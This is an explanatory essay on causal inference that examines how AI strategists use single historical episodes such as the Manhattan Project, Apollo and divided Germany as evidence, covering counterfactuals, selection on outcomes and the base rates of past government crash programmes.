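# The limits of single historical natural experiments as evidence in AI strategy

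## What a historical natural experiment is and how AI strategists use one

A natural experiment is an event outside the researcher's control that splits similar units into a treated group and an untreated group, as if by chance. Social scientists look for such events because they cannot rerun the past or, for example, randomly assign central planning to half the world's countries and compare the results forty years later. People who work on AI strategy, meaning how governments and companies should race for, direct or restrain advanced AI, face a harder version of this problem because the event they care about has not happened yet. Many of them turn to history, often to a single episode.

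The best-known example comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the US Congress. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published that November, contains 32 recommendations, ten of which the commissioners singled out as the most important. In the first of the ten, they urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their definition of AGI combined two rather different standards, being at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task. They proposed multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX Rating", a defence-procurement label that would give the AI supply chain national priority. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

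The recommendation names the wartime project and lists instruments but gives no argument connecting them. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, gave one in an interview with Axios (2025). He argued that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme were both contracts with industry to reach a set objective, so the United States should use contracts with AI companies to try to reach AGI first.

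Energy Secretary Chris Wright compared AI to the Manhattan Project on two occasions in February 2025. In Albuquerque on 25 February, Grover (2025) reported, he praised the wartime project for bringing an early end to the Second World War and saving American lives, and described the fast pace of AI as a second Manhattan Project. Three days later he visited Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the original project had enriched uranium. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* reports that he called for a "Manhattan Project 2", and the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) quotes him as saying that the country was at the start of "a new Manhattan Project". WPLN, a Nashville radio station, reported from the same visit that his department would promote nuclear energy at Oak Ridge,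 mainly to power AI, and that he thought it critical for the United States to win this race as it had won the first. Within four days, he had applied the comparison to the pace of technical change, a contest between countries and a plan for power supply.

The White House followed on 24 November 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14363. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and told the Energy Department to combine federal supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one platform for speeding up research. The White House press release, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), instead described the mission as "Inspired by the legacy of the Apollo Program". Wright cited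 both projects in a Department of Energy release. Since the Manhattan Project was a secret wartime weapons project and Apollo a public peacetime feat, the officials who compared Genesis to them probably wanted to convey scale and resolve more than any particular way of organising research.

The mission that followed looks little like either. A *crash programme* is a large, fast, centrally directed effort to reach one technical goal by a deadline, but Genesis has many goals, and its director, Darío Gil, calls it a "decade-long endeavor". Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion and industry partners another $2.5 billion in computing, model access and similar support, but Gil still described the mission as limited by funding. Both chambers of Congress had turned down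 a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft allowed roughly $467.8 million for Genesis-related work.

Strategists outside government have described a more definite programme. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk from AI, describes a "US National Project" in which the American government races to build advanced AI and then establishes unilateral control over its development worldwide. Barnett and Scher oppose the project, and rate its risks of war, authoritarian lock-in and losing control of the AI as high. They say it would have to keep a lead over other countries, avoid building misaligned systems (ones whose goals conflict with human interests) and turn a technical advantage into a decisive one. A precedent from 1945 might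 help in judging whether the project could keep its lead, but it is much harder to see what it could show about misalignment.

### The three standard comparisons

The United States began the Manhattan Project in 1942 and had built the first atomic bombs by the summer of 1945. People cite the project to argue that a government with enough money, authority and talent can develop an uncertain technology before a rival does.

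The Apollo program put people on the Moon in July 1969, eight years after President Kennedy set the goal. AI strategists use it to argue that a clear public goal with a deadline works in peacetime too, with private contractors doing much of the building.

Divided Germany is a different kind of case because it includes a comparison. From 1949 the East had a centrally planned economy and the West a market economy, and by reunification in 1990 the West was far richer. People who cite this contrast in arguments about AI take it to show that the economic system decides how well a country does, and that governments should therefore leave AI development to competing firms.

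The third lesson is in tension with the first two. Anyone who accepts all three at face value has to explain why central direction worked for the bomb but held back the East German economy. There may be a good explanation, such as that building one weapon is a narrower task than running a whole economy, but finding it requires asking what caused the outcome in each case.

### Two outcomes, one of them unseen

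A causal claim compares two versions of the same case, one with the cause and one without it. Statisticians call the cause the *treatment*, write the result with it as Y(1) and the result without it as Y(0), and define the effect as Y(1) − Y(0). Van Buuren's *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of Joyce, a patient who would live four more years with the standard treatment and one more year with a new operation. The operation's effect on her, relative to the standard treatment, is 1 − 4, or minus three years. But if she gets the standard treatment, her doctors can't observe how long she would have lived after the operation.

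Nobody can observe a case's outcome both with and without a treatment, so nobody can observe the treatment's effect on that case. Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. The unobserved outcome, what would have happened to the same case without the treatment, is the *counterfactual*. When Wright credits the Manhattan Project with shortening the war, the observed outcome, Y(1), is the war as it happened, and the counterfactual, Y(0), is the war without the project.

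Holland described two ways round the problem, both of which rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test. One is to assume that units are alike or that a unit stays the same over time. A person who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on concludes that the switch did it, because the lamp was off a moment earlier and lamps seldom come on by themselves. Laboratory scientists routinely rely on this assumption and prepare their samples carefully to make it plausible. It is less plausible for countries, since the United States of 1945 differed from the United States of 1941 in many ways besides having run a bomb programme.

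The other way is to estimate an average effect over many units rather than the effect on a single one. Some units get the treatment and others do not, and the researcher compares the two averages. The result depends heavily on how units end up in each group. Suppose a year-long arithmetic programme adds exactly 5 points to any pupil's test score. Without it, pupils with ambitious parents would score 70 and other pupils 60. If only the ambitious parents enrol their children, the enrolled pupils average 75 and the rest 60, so the estimated effect is 15 points, three times the true one. Holland showed that when a treatment affects everyone equally, the observed difference is the true effect plus whatever gap would have separated the groups anyway, which here is 15 = 5 + 10. Parental ambition is a *confounder*, something that affects both who gets the treatment and the outcome, and so distorts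 the comparison.

A lottery removes this bias. If a researcher draws 50 names for the programme from 100 pupils, half of each kind, both groups will contain nearly the same mix of parents, and the gap between their averages will usually be within about two points of the true effect of 5. Randomised experiments are so well regarded because the lottery also balances every other difference between pupils, including ones the researcher has never thought of.

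Now suppose the school has only two pupils, one of each kind, and a coin toss decides who gets the single place. If the stronger pupil wins it, the comparison gives 75 − 60, or 15 points. If the weaker one wins, it gives 65 − 70, or minus 5, and a helpful programme looks harmful. The two results average 5, the true effect, but only one of them will occur, and either is wrong by 10 points. The toss is fair, but with one pupil in each group it cannot balance strong and weak pupils between the groups. Holland therefore required, for the statistical solution, that the population not consist of "one or two units".

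A historical case has the same problem as the two-pupil school, and usually a worse one, because the treatment usually wasn't assigned at random. The sample size is the number of times the treatment was applied separately, however many people it reached. East Germany had about 16 million inhabitants when the Berlin Wall fell, but it is still one case (N=1) because they were all put under central planning together.

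### What a natural experiment borrows from a lottery

Some scholars reserve the term "natural experiment" for cases in which a third party assigns people to groups by lottery. After the 2002 elections, for example, Texas state senators drew slips of paper from a bowl to settle whether they would serve two years or four before facing voters again. Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, describes using lotteries of this kind in three states to study whether shorter terms change how legislators behave.

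Most researchers use the term "natural experiment" more loosely, for situations without an actual lottery. The political scientist Thad Dunning, in a 2008 definition that Titiunik quotes, asks only for a credible claim that the assignment is "as if" random. Titiunik's example is Copenhagen, which in 1996 gave four of its fifteen districts their own local administrations for four years. The economist David Dreyer Lassen compared turnout in those four districts with turnout in the rest at a 2000 referendum on whether to extend the scheme or scrap it. Officials had chosen the four districts to be representative of the city, not by lottery.

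The Copenhagen study is also a *quasi-experiment*, the broader term for any comparison of treated and untreated units in which nobody randomly assigned the treatment. A natural experiment in Dunning's sense is a quasi-experiment in which researchers also argue that some outside event assigned the treatment roughly at random.

Titiunik distrusts that extra argument. She imagines someone stacking applications on a desk, blowing a fan at them and accepting whichever fall to the floor. If the stack was in alphabetical order, the applications on top were more likely to fall, and because surnames are correlated with ethnicity, the two groups would differ in ethnicity and everything that goes with it. She concludes that chance alone does not make groups comparable. The lottery works because its designers know the odds and know that the odds are unrelated to the outcome. In a natural experiment the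 researcher knows neither, so Titiunik considers the two designs different in kind, not degree. She does grant that natural experiments have an advantage over ordinary observational studies, because the outside event has a date and researchers can check whether the groups looked alike before it.

Her objection matters for Germany. The wartime Allies did not draw the line across the country according to how productive the Germans on each side would be, which makes the case very attractive. But the regions on either side may still have been different, and only evidence from before the division can settle whether they were.

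*Internal validity* is the degree to which a comparison gives the true effect for the cases it covers. The 15-point estimate for the arithmetic programme lacks it, because 10 of the points came from the parents. *External validity* is the degree to which an effect found in one setting would hold in another. The true 5-point effect might disappear in a school that already teaches arithmetic for two hours a day. Holland warned that where effects vary widely from unit to unit, even a carefully estimated average can be irrelevant to the one unit somebody cares about. For AI strategists, that unit is a future AI programme, which is always outside the sample.

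### Resemblance and effect

An analogy is a claim that one thing resembles another, while a natural experiment is evidence that one thing had an effect on another. The two are easy to confuse, and both kinds of claim appear in one sentence of Trump's order, which says the effort should be "comparable" to the Manhattan Project, which was "instrumental" to victory in the war. A reader can test the comparison by listing similarities and differences between AI and the bomb. That list can't test whether the Manhattan Project was instrumental, because that depends on how the war would have gone without it.

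Analogies have legitimate uses. The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison has "won out" over its many competitors and that much of it misleads. But Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, accepts one part of it, that in both fields a single person can make a decision that endangers millions. This claim only describes a resemblance, so we can judge whether it is true without a counterfactual.

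AI strategists more often treat the Manhattan Project and Apollo as if they were natural experiments, but neither has a control group. We can't compare the United States of 1942 with a country that had the same physicists, factories and war but no bomb programme, or the United States of 1961 with an otherwise identical country that had no Moon programme. Divided Germany does have an untreated side, but there is only one unit on each side of the border.

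Kuiken's argument needs even more evidence than Wright's, which concerns what would have happened in one war. Kuiken's claim is closer to a general rule, that government contracts with industry achieve very hard technical goals, and his evidence is two programmes that both succeeded.

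## Turning a historical comparison into a claim that can be tested

Kuiken and Wright both credit the Manhattan Project with an effect, but neither describes the effect precisely enough for anyone to check it. A full causal claim about a historical episode has the form "in this case, this treatment, rather than this alternative, led to this outcome within this time". The alternative matters as much as the treatment because it determines which counterfactual we have to imagine.

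The slogan "the Manhattan Project shows that we need a national AI project" combines a claim about the 1940s, a prediction that AI would go the same way, and a judgement that the result would be worth having. Evidence from the 1940s bears directly only on the historical claim, so that is the one to state in full.

### Filling in the five parts

The political scientist Jack Levy (2008), in *Case Studies*, thinks researchers should ask of any case study "what is this a case of?" On this view, parts of the Cuban missile crisis are cases of coercive diplomacy or crisis management, but the crisis itself is not a case. The Manhattan Project can likewise be a case of a crash programme, of an apparent race between states, or of scientists building something they feared. The slogan is about the project as a crash programme, and the treated unit is the United States.

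The treatment is harder to define. For the Manhattan Project, the wartime government spent $2 billion, gave the project first call on scarce materials, put the Army in charge and gathered physicists in secret laboratories. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asks for funding, contracts and procurement priority in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), but doesn't mention Army command or secrecy. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, think the bomb-builders could not have succeeded without isolating experts in a remote laboratory under strict secrecy. If they are right, the commissioners are relying on the success of a different treatment from the one they propose.

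People who use the slogan usually don't say what the project should be compared with. In 1942 the US government could have kept to the smaller research contracts it was already giving universities, or put off the large effort until after the war. The project may only have produced a bomb sooner than continued modest research would have, although with no bomb work at all there would have been no bomb. For AI, the obvious alternative to a national project is that private companies carry on as they are, whereas nobody in 1942 was building atomic bombs for profit. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of early attempts to govern nuclear weapons, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) list among the main differences between the two technologies that states funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, while private firms do most AI development.

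The commissioners refer to more than one outcome, both "racing to and acquiring" AGI and "U.S. AGI leadership", which suggests staying ahead afterwards. The United States acquired the bomb first but was the only nuclear power for just four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949. Martin and Halina add that the project was a clear success only if we judge it by whether the device worked. They are much less sure it succeeded if we judge it by how well people managed the technology, because the Army used the bombs on cities over many scientists' objections and an arms race followed.

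The time span depends on which start date we use. Zaidi and Dafoe date the project from October 1941, three years and nine months before the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, in July 1945. According to *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, it got going when General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942, two years and ten months before the test. Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilárd had written to President Roosevelt about the bomb in August 1939, almost six years before Trinity. Someone still trying to persuade a government to start a national AI project should probably count from the letter.

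With all five parts in place, the historical half of the slogan might read as follows:

> In the United States, a secret, Army-run crash programme costing $2 billion, rather than the university research contracts of 1941, led to a working atomic bomb within three years of August 1942.

A historian could find evidence against this claim, for example by showing that the university contracts would have led to a bomb almost as soon.

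### One project, several lessons

The commissioners cite the Manhattan Project as a model, but some people who worry about AI risk cite it as a warning. Szilárd and other physicists, many of them refugees from Nazi rule, pressed for an American bomb because they feared Hitler would get one first, but Germany never mounted a comparable effort. On this reading, the scientists' mistake brought nuclear weapons into the world years early, perhaps by a decade. The same people point to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the number at four. They advise confirming that rivals are racing to build AI before speeding up in response.

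In *Why would anyone build it?*, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026) asks why people at AI companies keep building something they think might destroy civilisation. He searched Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for the physicists' reasons for building it. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls warned that the bomb would kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. They still favoured building one, because Germany might be building one too and the best reply would be a counter-threat. James Chadwick decided in the spring of 1941 that the bomb was inevitable, started taking sleeping pills, and two years later headed the British mission to the Manhattan Project. Tallarita concludes that if superintelligent AI is feasible, it is "extremely likely" that someone will build it.

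Zaidi and Dafoe look mainly at what happened once the bomb existed. In March 1946 a group of American officials and their advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that a United Nations agency own the world's fissionable raw materials and run every nuclear activity with a military use. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a harsher version to the UN that June as official American policy. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained in the vote that December, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that governments may seriously consider schemes that would normally look naive if the technology is disruptive enough and international politics is already in crisis.

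| Lesson | Case | Treatment | Alternative | Outcome | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programmes work | United States | Crash programme to build the bomb | University research contracts of 1941 | A working bomb | August 1942 to July 1945 |
| Imagined races are dangerous | United States | Scientists' fear of a German bomb | Accurate knowledge of the German effort | Nuclear weapons arrive years sooner | 1939 to the mid-1950s |
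| Builders carry on despite fear | Physicists in the British and American projects | Belief that an enemy would build the bomb | Belief that nobody else could | They keep working | 1940 to 1945 |
| Radical international control can get a hearing | US government | Sudden public proof of the bomb's power, after a catastrophic war | A weapon that emerged gradually in peacetime | The government offers to give up the bomb | August 1945 to December 1946 |

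When the comparison is stated this way, the commissioners and the people who fear imagined races agree about much of the history. Both think the United States got the bomb sooner because it ran a crash program. They disagree about whether getting it sooner was good, and more research on the project's speed won't settle that.

Other disagreements shrink in the same way. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) argues that the lesson for AI is that scientists have considerable influence and so a heavy moral responsibility. Martin and Halina draw nearly the opposite lesson, citing the Franck Report, in which physicists at Chicago unsuccessfully urged the government not to use the bomb militarily. But scientists may have had a lot of influence over one outcome, whether the project began in 1941, and very little over a later one, what the Army did with the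 bomb in 1945.

One lesson that *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) draws from the failure of Baruch's plan is that international agreements are hard, especially with dictatorships, though its author is unsure which lessons matter most. Another, from ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War*, is that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be in humanity's interest. Both are plausible, but Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. If so, the plan would probably have failed even if the Soviet Union had been a democracy or had cared less about sovereignty, and we cannot attribute the failure to either cause alone.

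### What one case can support

A single case is enough to prove that something is possible. Levy compares a case study that merely illustrates a theory to an existence proof in mathematics, which shows that a kind of object exists by producing one. The Army set up the Manhattan District in August 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945, so a government can go from a new organisation to a working nuclear weapon in 35 months. This claim needs no counterfactual, because it is only about what happened, not what caused it.

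The Trinity test, however, proved only that a device can be built rapidly when its basic science is already in place. Martin and Halina point out that by 1942 the Manhattan Project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, and that it had an unmistakable goal, since everyone who saw the test knew it had worked.

One counterexample can also refute a universal law. Trinity, for example, refutes the claim that central direction always holds technology back. Levy adds that measurement error must be low, which in practice means that researchers must have classified the case correctly. The Baruch Plan refutes the law that no state with a monopoly on a powerful weapon ever offers to give it up only if Baruch's offer was sincere. That is open to doubt because Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet resources first, while the United States would have given up little in the early stages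 and could have backed out. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

Likewise, a case of Y without X counts against the claim that Y happens only when X is present. John Gerring's *Techniques for Choosing Cases*, a chapter of his 2007 book on case studies, gives the example of a theory that politics is stable only in fairly homogeneous countries, or in divided ones whose divisions cut across each other. Arend Lijphart studied the Netherlands, where the divisions reinforced each other but politics was still peaceful, and many scholars think this one case refuted the theory. The Manhattan Project similarly counts against the plausible claim that governments pay for crash programmes only after somebody has shown that the technology works. American leaders approved the project mainly on pen-and-paper calculations, as *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* recounts, before anyone had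 achieved a chain reaction.

A success cannot, however, show that the conditions present were necessary. Martin and Halina say that for the project to succeed so fast, the science had to be ready, the problem clear, the experts concentrated, the money nearly unlimited and the staff terrified of failure. All five may have mattered, but because all five were present, the case can't show what would have happened without one of them. Britain, France and China built bombs by 1964 without any threat from Hitler, but this doesn't refute Martin and Halina, because their claim is about speed and the later builders already knew that a bomb would work.

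A single case cannot by itself establish an average effect or a probability of success. The 35 months to Trinity do not show how much time crash programmes save on average. Nor does Trinity show how often they succeed, since it could have come from a kind of programme that works nine times in ten or one that works one time in ten. Tallarita's "extremely likely" has the same problem. His example of the physicists shows that people will sometimes build something they think could wipe out humanity. To estimate how often they will, he would need other cases, including technologies that people feared and gave up.

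Zaidi and Dafoe accept this limit for their own study, which they label "n=1". They say a single large shock to the decision-makers could have changed how the episode ended. They therefore put less weight on the ending than on the many earlier moments that show how officials took in information, formed beliefs and chose strategies.

### Least-likely cases and the theory behind them

Some single cases are stronger evidence than others. In 1975 the political scientist Harry Eckstein argued that a case could be "crucial" to a theory, meaning that nobody could stay confident in the theory unless the case closely fitted it. Researchers more often use a weaker version. In a *least-likely* case, the outcome the theory predicts happens even though everything else points against it, which supports the theory. In a *most-likely* case, the predicted outcome fails to happen even though everything else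 points towards it, which damages the theory.

Evidence supports a theory to the extent that it would be surprising if the theory were false. In an example Gerring borrows from the philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, a soothsayer says you will meet a dark stranger. If you do, you learn almost nothing about her powers, but if she also gives the correct number of hairs on the stranger's head, you should start to take her seriously. The standard scientific example is the solar eclipse of May 1919. Einstein's theory implied that stars near the sun would appear out of place by a specific amount. No rival theory implied the same amount, and observers found the shift Einstein's theory predicted.

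Social scientists seldom have predictions that sharp, so they look for hard cases. Lily Tsai studied villages in China to test whether strong religious or family networks lead to better local government. One of them, Li Settlement in Fujian province, was poor and isolated and had no democratic institutions, yet it had paved roads with drainage ditches, which were rare in rural China. The usual explanations would all have predicted worse roads, which makes social solidarity a more convincing explanation. Levy calls this the "Sinatra inference", after the lyric "If I can make it there, I'll make it anywhere".

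Deciding which cases are hard is difficult. Tsai could call Li Settlement least likely only because she already had a theory of what normally produces good local government. Gerring accepts that the method depends heavily on the quality of the theory, and adds that most methodologists doubt that any one case can be crucial. Steffen Hertog, a political scientist, calls the older grounds for choosing such cases "relatively hazy". Scholars also disagree about combining least-likely cases with process tracing, which tests a causal explanation against evidence from within one case. Ingo Rohlfing reports that Beach and Pedersen think the combination makes no sense, although the value of least-likely cases had been one of the few things qualitative researchers seemed to agree on.

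How much the Manhattan Project's success counts as evidence depends on the theory one starts with. Someone who thinks scientific uncertainty usually makes crash programmes fail will note that nobody had achieved a chain reaction in early 1942, call the bomb a least-likely case and give its success a lot of weight. Martin and Halina, who think the science was largely done and the other conditions were unusually good, would have to call it an easy case, and success in an easy case is weak evidence for crash programmes in general. Both sides are looking at the same three years, but they disagree about what makes such programmes succeed, which is the question the case was meant to answer.

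One partial solution is to use forecasts that people made before they knew the result. In 1942, German physicists and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, thought an atomic bomb would take three to four years. The Americans took about three. By that standard, the American speed was impressive but not astonishing, although the Germans were estimating what Germany could do with far less money.

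## Asking how the case was chosen: Apollo and the programmes that failed

Kuiken's two examples, the Manhattan Project and Apollo, both reached their goals. A claim about either can have all five parts and still mislead if people cite these programmes because they worked and leave out similar ones that didn't. A reader can check for this by asking why someone thought of this case and what else they could have picked.

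### Two programmes to reach the Moon

The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space on 12 April 1961. Six weeks later, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. Apollo 11 did so in July 1969. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Deborah Stine, Congressional Research Service, 2009) puts Apollo's cost at $19.4 billion over 14 fiscal years, or about $98 billion in 2008 dollars. Spending peaked in 1966 at 0.4% of GDP, the same share as the Manhattan Project in its peak year. In a $30 trillion economy, that share would be $120 billion a year, whereas federal agencies have so far committed a little over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission.

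Apollo is better evidence than the bomb in one respect, because we know roughly what the United States would otherwise have tried to do. NASA's long-range plan from before Kennedy's speech put a Moon landing some time after 1970. So the full claim is that a crash programme, rather than that plan, put Americans on the Moon by July 1969. The crash programme may have saved only a few years, or far more, since Congress had not agreed to pay for the earlier plan and might never have done so.

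The Soviet Union also tried to land someone on the Moon. Its leaders committed to this only in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy, and they split the work among rival design bureaus. Sergei Korolev's bureau got the landing, and Vladimir Chelomei's got a separate flight around the Moon. Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines, quarrelled with Korolev over propellants and would not build the engines he wanted, so Korolev turned to a bureau that made aircraft engines. Korolev died in January 1966. The first stage of his N1 rocket had 30 engines, which its builders never fired together on the ground. The rocket failed on all four launches between February 1969 and November 1972, and the government stopped the programme in 1974.

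In the Moon race, Soviet design bureaus competed for money and missions, while NASA chose one route to the Moon and paid contractors to follow it. This doesn't fit well with some people's reading of the race as a victory of the market economy over the planned one, and someone could just as easily conclude that central direction beat competition. But the Soviet programme also started later, lost its chief designer and skipped an important test, and nobody can tell from two programmes which of these differences mattered. The Soviet effort was still a crash programme with the same goal as Apollo, and it failed, so anyone who counts Apollo as evidence about crash programmes has to count the Soviet one too.

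### Choosing cases by how they ended

*Selection on the outcome* means choosing cases because they turned out a certain way, such as studying only successes. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) showed how badly this can mislead. Scholars who wanted to know why some poor countries grew quickly had mostly studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. In all five, the government kept tight control over workers during the years of fastest growth, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes pointed out that they still needed to find out whether slow-growing countries repressed labour too.

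Geddes scored developing countries on labour repression from 1, for free unions and legal strikes, to 4, for banned or wholly controlled unions or very severe violence against workers. She then compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries, differences in repression accounted for 56% of the differences in growth. In a much larger sample of developing countries they accounted for 7%, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. Some theorists who linked repression to growth had meant their argument to apply only to countries that had already partly industrialised, so Geddes also looked at those at least as advanced as South Korea, where the figure was 1%. She did not claim to have refuted the theory, since other causes could be hiding a real effect, but the pattern that had suggested it did not hold outside East Asia.

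The East Asian result is the more useful warning for AI strategists, because a specialist in the region would naturally study those countries without choosing them for their growth. But income per head in East Asia grew by 5.2% a year on average, against 1.0% in Africa, so choosing by region came close to choosing by growth. Similarly, choosing crash programmes because they are famous probably comes close to choosing them because they succeeded.

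Suppose governments had run 1,000 crash programmes and 250 had succeeded. If 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures became famous, there would be 200 famous successes and 75 famous failures. About 73% of the famous programmes would then be successes, although only 25% of all programmes succeeded. Someone who picked two famous programmes at random would have a 53% chance of getting two successes.

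Anyone who knew how much more likely successes are than failures to become famous could correct the distortion. In this example they are eight times as likely, so the ratio of successes to failures among famous programmes, 200 to 75, is eight times the true ratio of 1 to 3. But these percentages are only an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. No correction works when someone picks a programme because it succeeded, since that choice guarantees a success.

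David Collier and James Mahoney, in *Insights and Pitfalls*, argue that researchers should worry about selection bias, the problem Geddes raises, even if they don't want to generalise. They also complain that debates about it get stuck on disagreements over what the outcome is. The same disagreement arises over crash programmes. If the outcome is reaching the goal, Apollo succeeded and the N1 failed. If it is reaching the goal sooner, nobody can classify a programme without first estimating when the goal would have been reached without it.

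People who warn against racing can also choose cases by their outcome. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* adds two more imagined races to the German bomb and the missile gap. In the mid-1950s American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. In 1956 the Soviets had about 30 of the feared M-4 type. In the 1970s the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, in violation of a new treaty, because it assumed that the United States would cheat. President Nixon had already shut down the American programme. Belfield chose these cases because the fear behind them was mistaken, so they can't show how often such fears are mistaken. He mentions some cases that point the other way, such as the American estimate that the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic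 bomb, when they needed only four years.

### Programmes that missed their goals

Politicians have often announced crash programmes. Two of the five below began as deliberate imitations of the atomic bomb project and the Moon landing. In January 1971 President Nixon asked for the kind of concentrated effort against cancer that had split the atom and taken man to the Moon. In November 1973, after Arab countries cut off oil supplies, he promised energy independence "in the spirit of Apollo, with the determination of the Manhattan Project".

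| Programme | Goal | Deadline | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US war on cancer, 1971 | Conquer cancer | 1976, in a resolution of Congress | $1.6 billion authorised for the first three years | No general cure. The death rate rose until 1991, then fell by about a third over three decades |
| Project Independence, 1973 | Be able to meet US energy needs without foreign sources | 1980 | About $40 billion for energy research in 1975–80, in 2008 dollars | Net imports met 37% of US oil demand in 1980, up from 35% in 1973 |
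| Fifth Generation Computer Systems, Japan, 1982 | Parallel computers that reason by logic | 1992 | More than ¥50 billion, about $400 million | Working prototypes that industry hardly used |
| Strategic Defense Initiative, US, 1983 | Make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" | None fixed | About $30 billion by 1993 | No shield against missiles |
| Operation Warp Speed, US, 2020 | 300 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine | First doses by January 2021 | About $18 billion by late 2020 | First vaccine authorised in December 2020, about 64 million doses released by the end of January |

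Some of these entries are debatable. Project Independence had no single budget, so its cost is Stine's figure for all federal research on energy technology in its peak years. Cancer deaths eventually fell, but much of the decline came from people smoking less. Defenders of the Strategic Defense Initiative say it helped end the Cold War, but that was not the goal President Reagan announced. Operation Warp Speed got vaccines out within a year, but only about 3 million people were vaccinated by the end of December 2020, when officials had hoped to reach 20 million. I count it as a success below because it met its main deadline.

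Adding the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the Soviet lunar programme makes eight programmes, three of which succeeded. That gives a *base rate*, the share of past cases in which something happened, of 38%. But the base rate depends on the *reference class*, the set of past cases from which one takes it:

- Among the six American programmes, three succeeded, or 50%.
- Among the four that had a fixed technical goal and fairly mature science behind them (the bomb, the two Moon programmes and the vaccine), three succeeded, or 75%.
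- Of the two that a president explicitly modelled on the bomb and the Moon landing, neither succeeded.
- The only one meant to produce a new kind of computer, Japan's Fifth Generation, failed.

A national AGI project would belong to more than one of these classes, and to others that nobody has thought of. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem, and no formula solves it. A careful analyst can report the rates for several reasonable classes and explain why one seems closest. If the class is chosen after seeing the rates, through carelessness or partisanship, the reported rate here could be anywhere from 0% to 75%.

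Even the list of eight is not a proper sample, because all eight are fairly well known. Stine describes another programme that few people now remember, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, through which the US government backed large fuel projects that industry thought too risky. It closed in 1986, after energy prices had fallen and the Reagan administration had withdrawn its support. Counting it would lower the success rate to three in nine, and there are probably many more like it. The programmes are also not independent, since Nixon was copying two of the successes.

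### What the successes had in common

Anyone who thinks the 75% class is the right one has to explain why a fixed goal and mature science should matter. Stine compared the bomb and Moon programmes with federal energy research after the 1973 oil embargo to find out why energy research had done worse. Funding explains little of the difference. When energy spending was highest, from 1975 to 1980, the government spent about $7 billion a year on energy technology in 2008 dollars, which matches Apollo's annual average and exceeds the Manhattan Project's $4 billion. However, energy spending peaked at only 0.1% of GDP.

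She found two larger differences, in the goal and in the customer. The bomb-builders had to make a bomb and NASA had to land people on the Moon, while energy researchers had to diversify supply, protect the environment and make technologies that could sell, aims that sometimes conflicted. The government was the customer for the bomb and the Moon landing, so their market price didn't matter, but new energy technologies had to win over private buyers. Operation Warp Speed fits this pattern, because the government ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance. The Strategic Defense Initiative doesn't, because it failed even though the government would have been its only customer.

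*Could a new "Manhattan Project" produce radically new energy sources?* (Fabius Maximus, 2010) argues that the underlying science was already well developed for both the Manhattan Project and Apollo, as Martin and Halina also argue for the bomb. The same is plausible for several other successful programmes. By 2020 researchers had learned from two earlier coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, which protein a vaccine should target. By contrast, a panel of the American Physical Society concluded in 1987 that it would take a decade or more of research just to find out whether laser and particle-beam weapons could work in a missile shield. And in 1971 biologists did not yet know that normal cells carry the genes that can turn them cancerous, which Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus's group showed in 1976.

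The Soviet programme had the same goal as Apollo, the same physics and the same kind of customer, so these conditions are not enough for success. They could still be necessary, but there is reason to doubt that too, because people judge how mature a science was after they know whether the project worked. Before the Trinity test, a cautious physicist might well have called the bomb's science immature.

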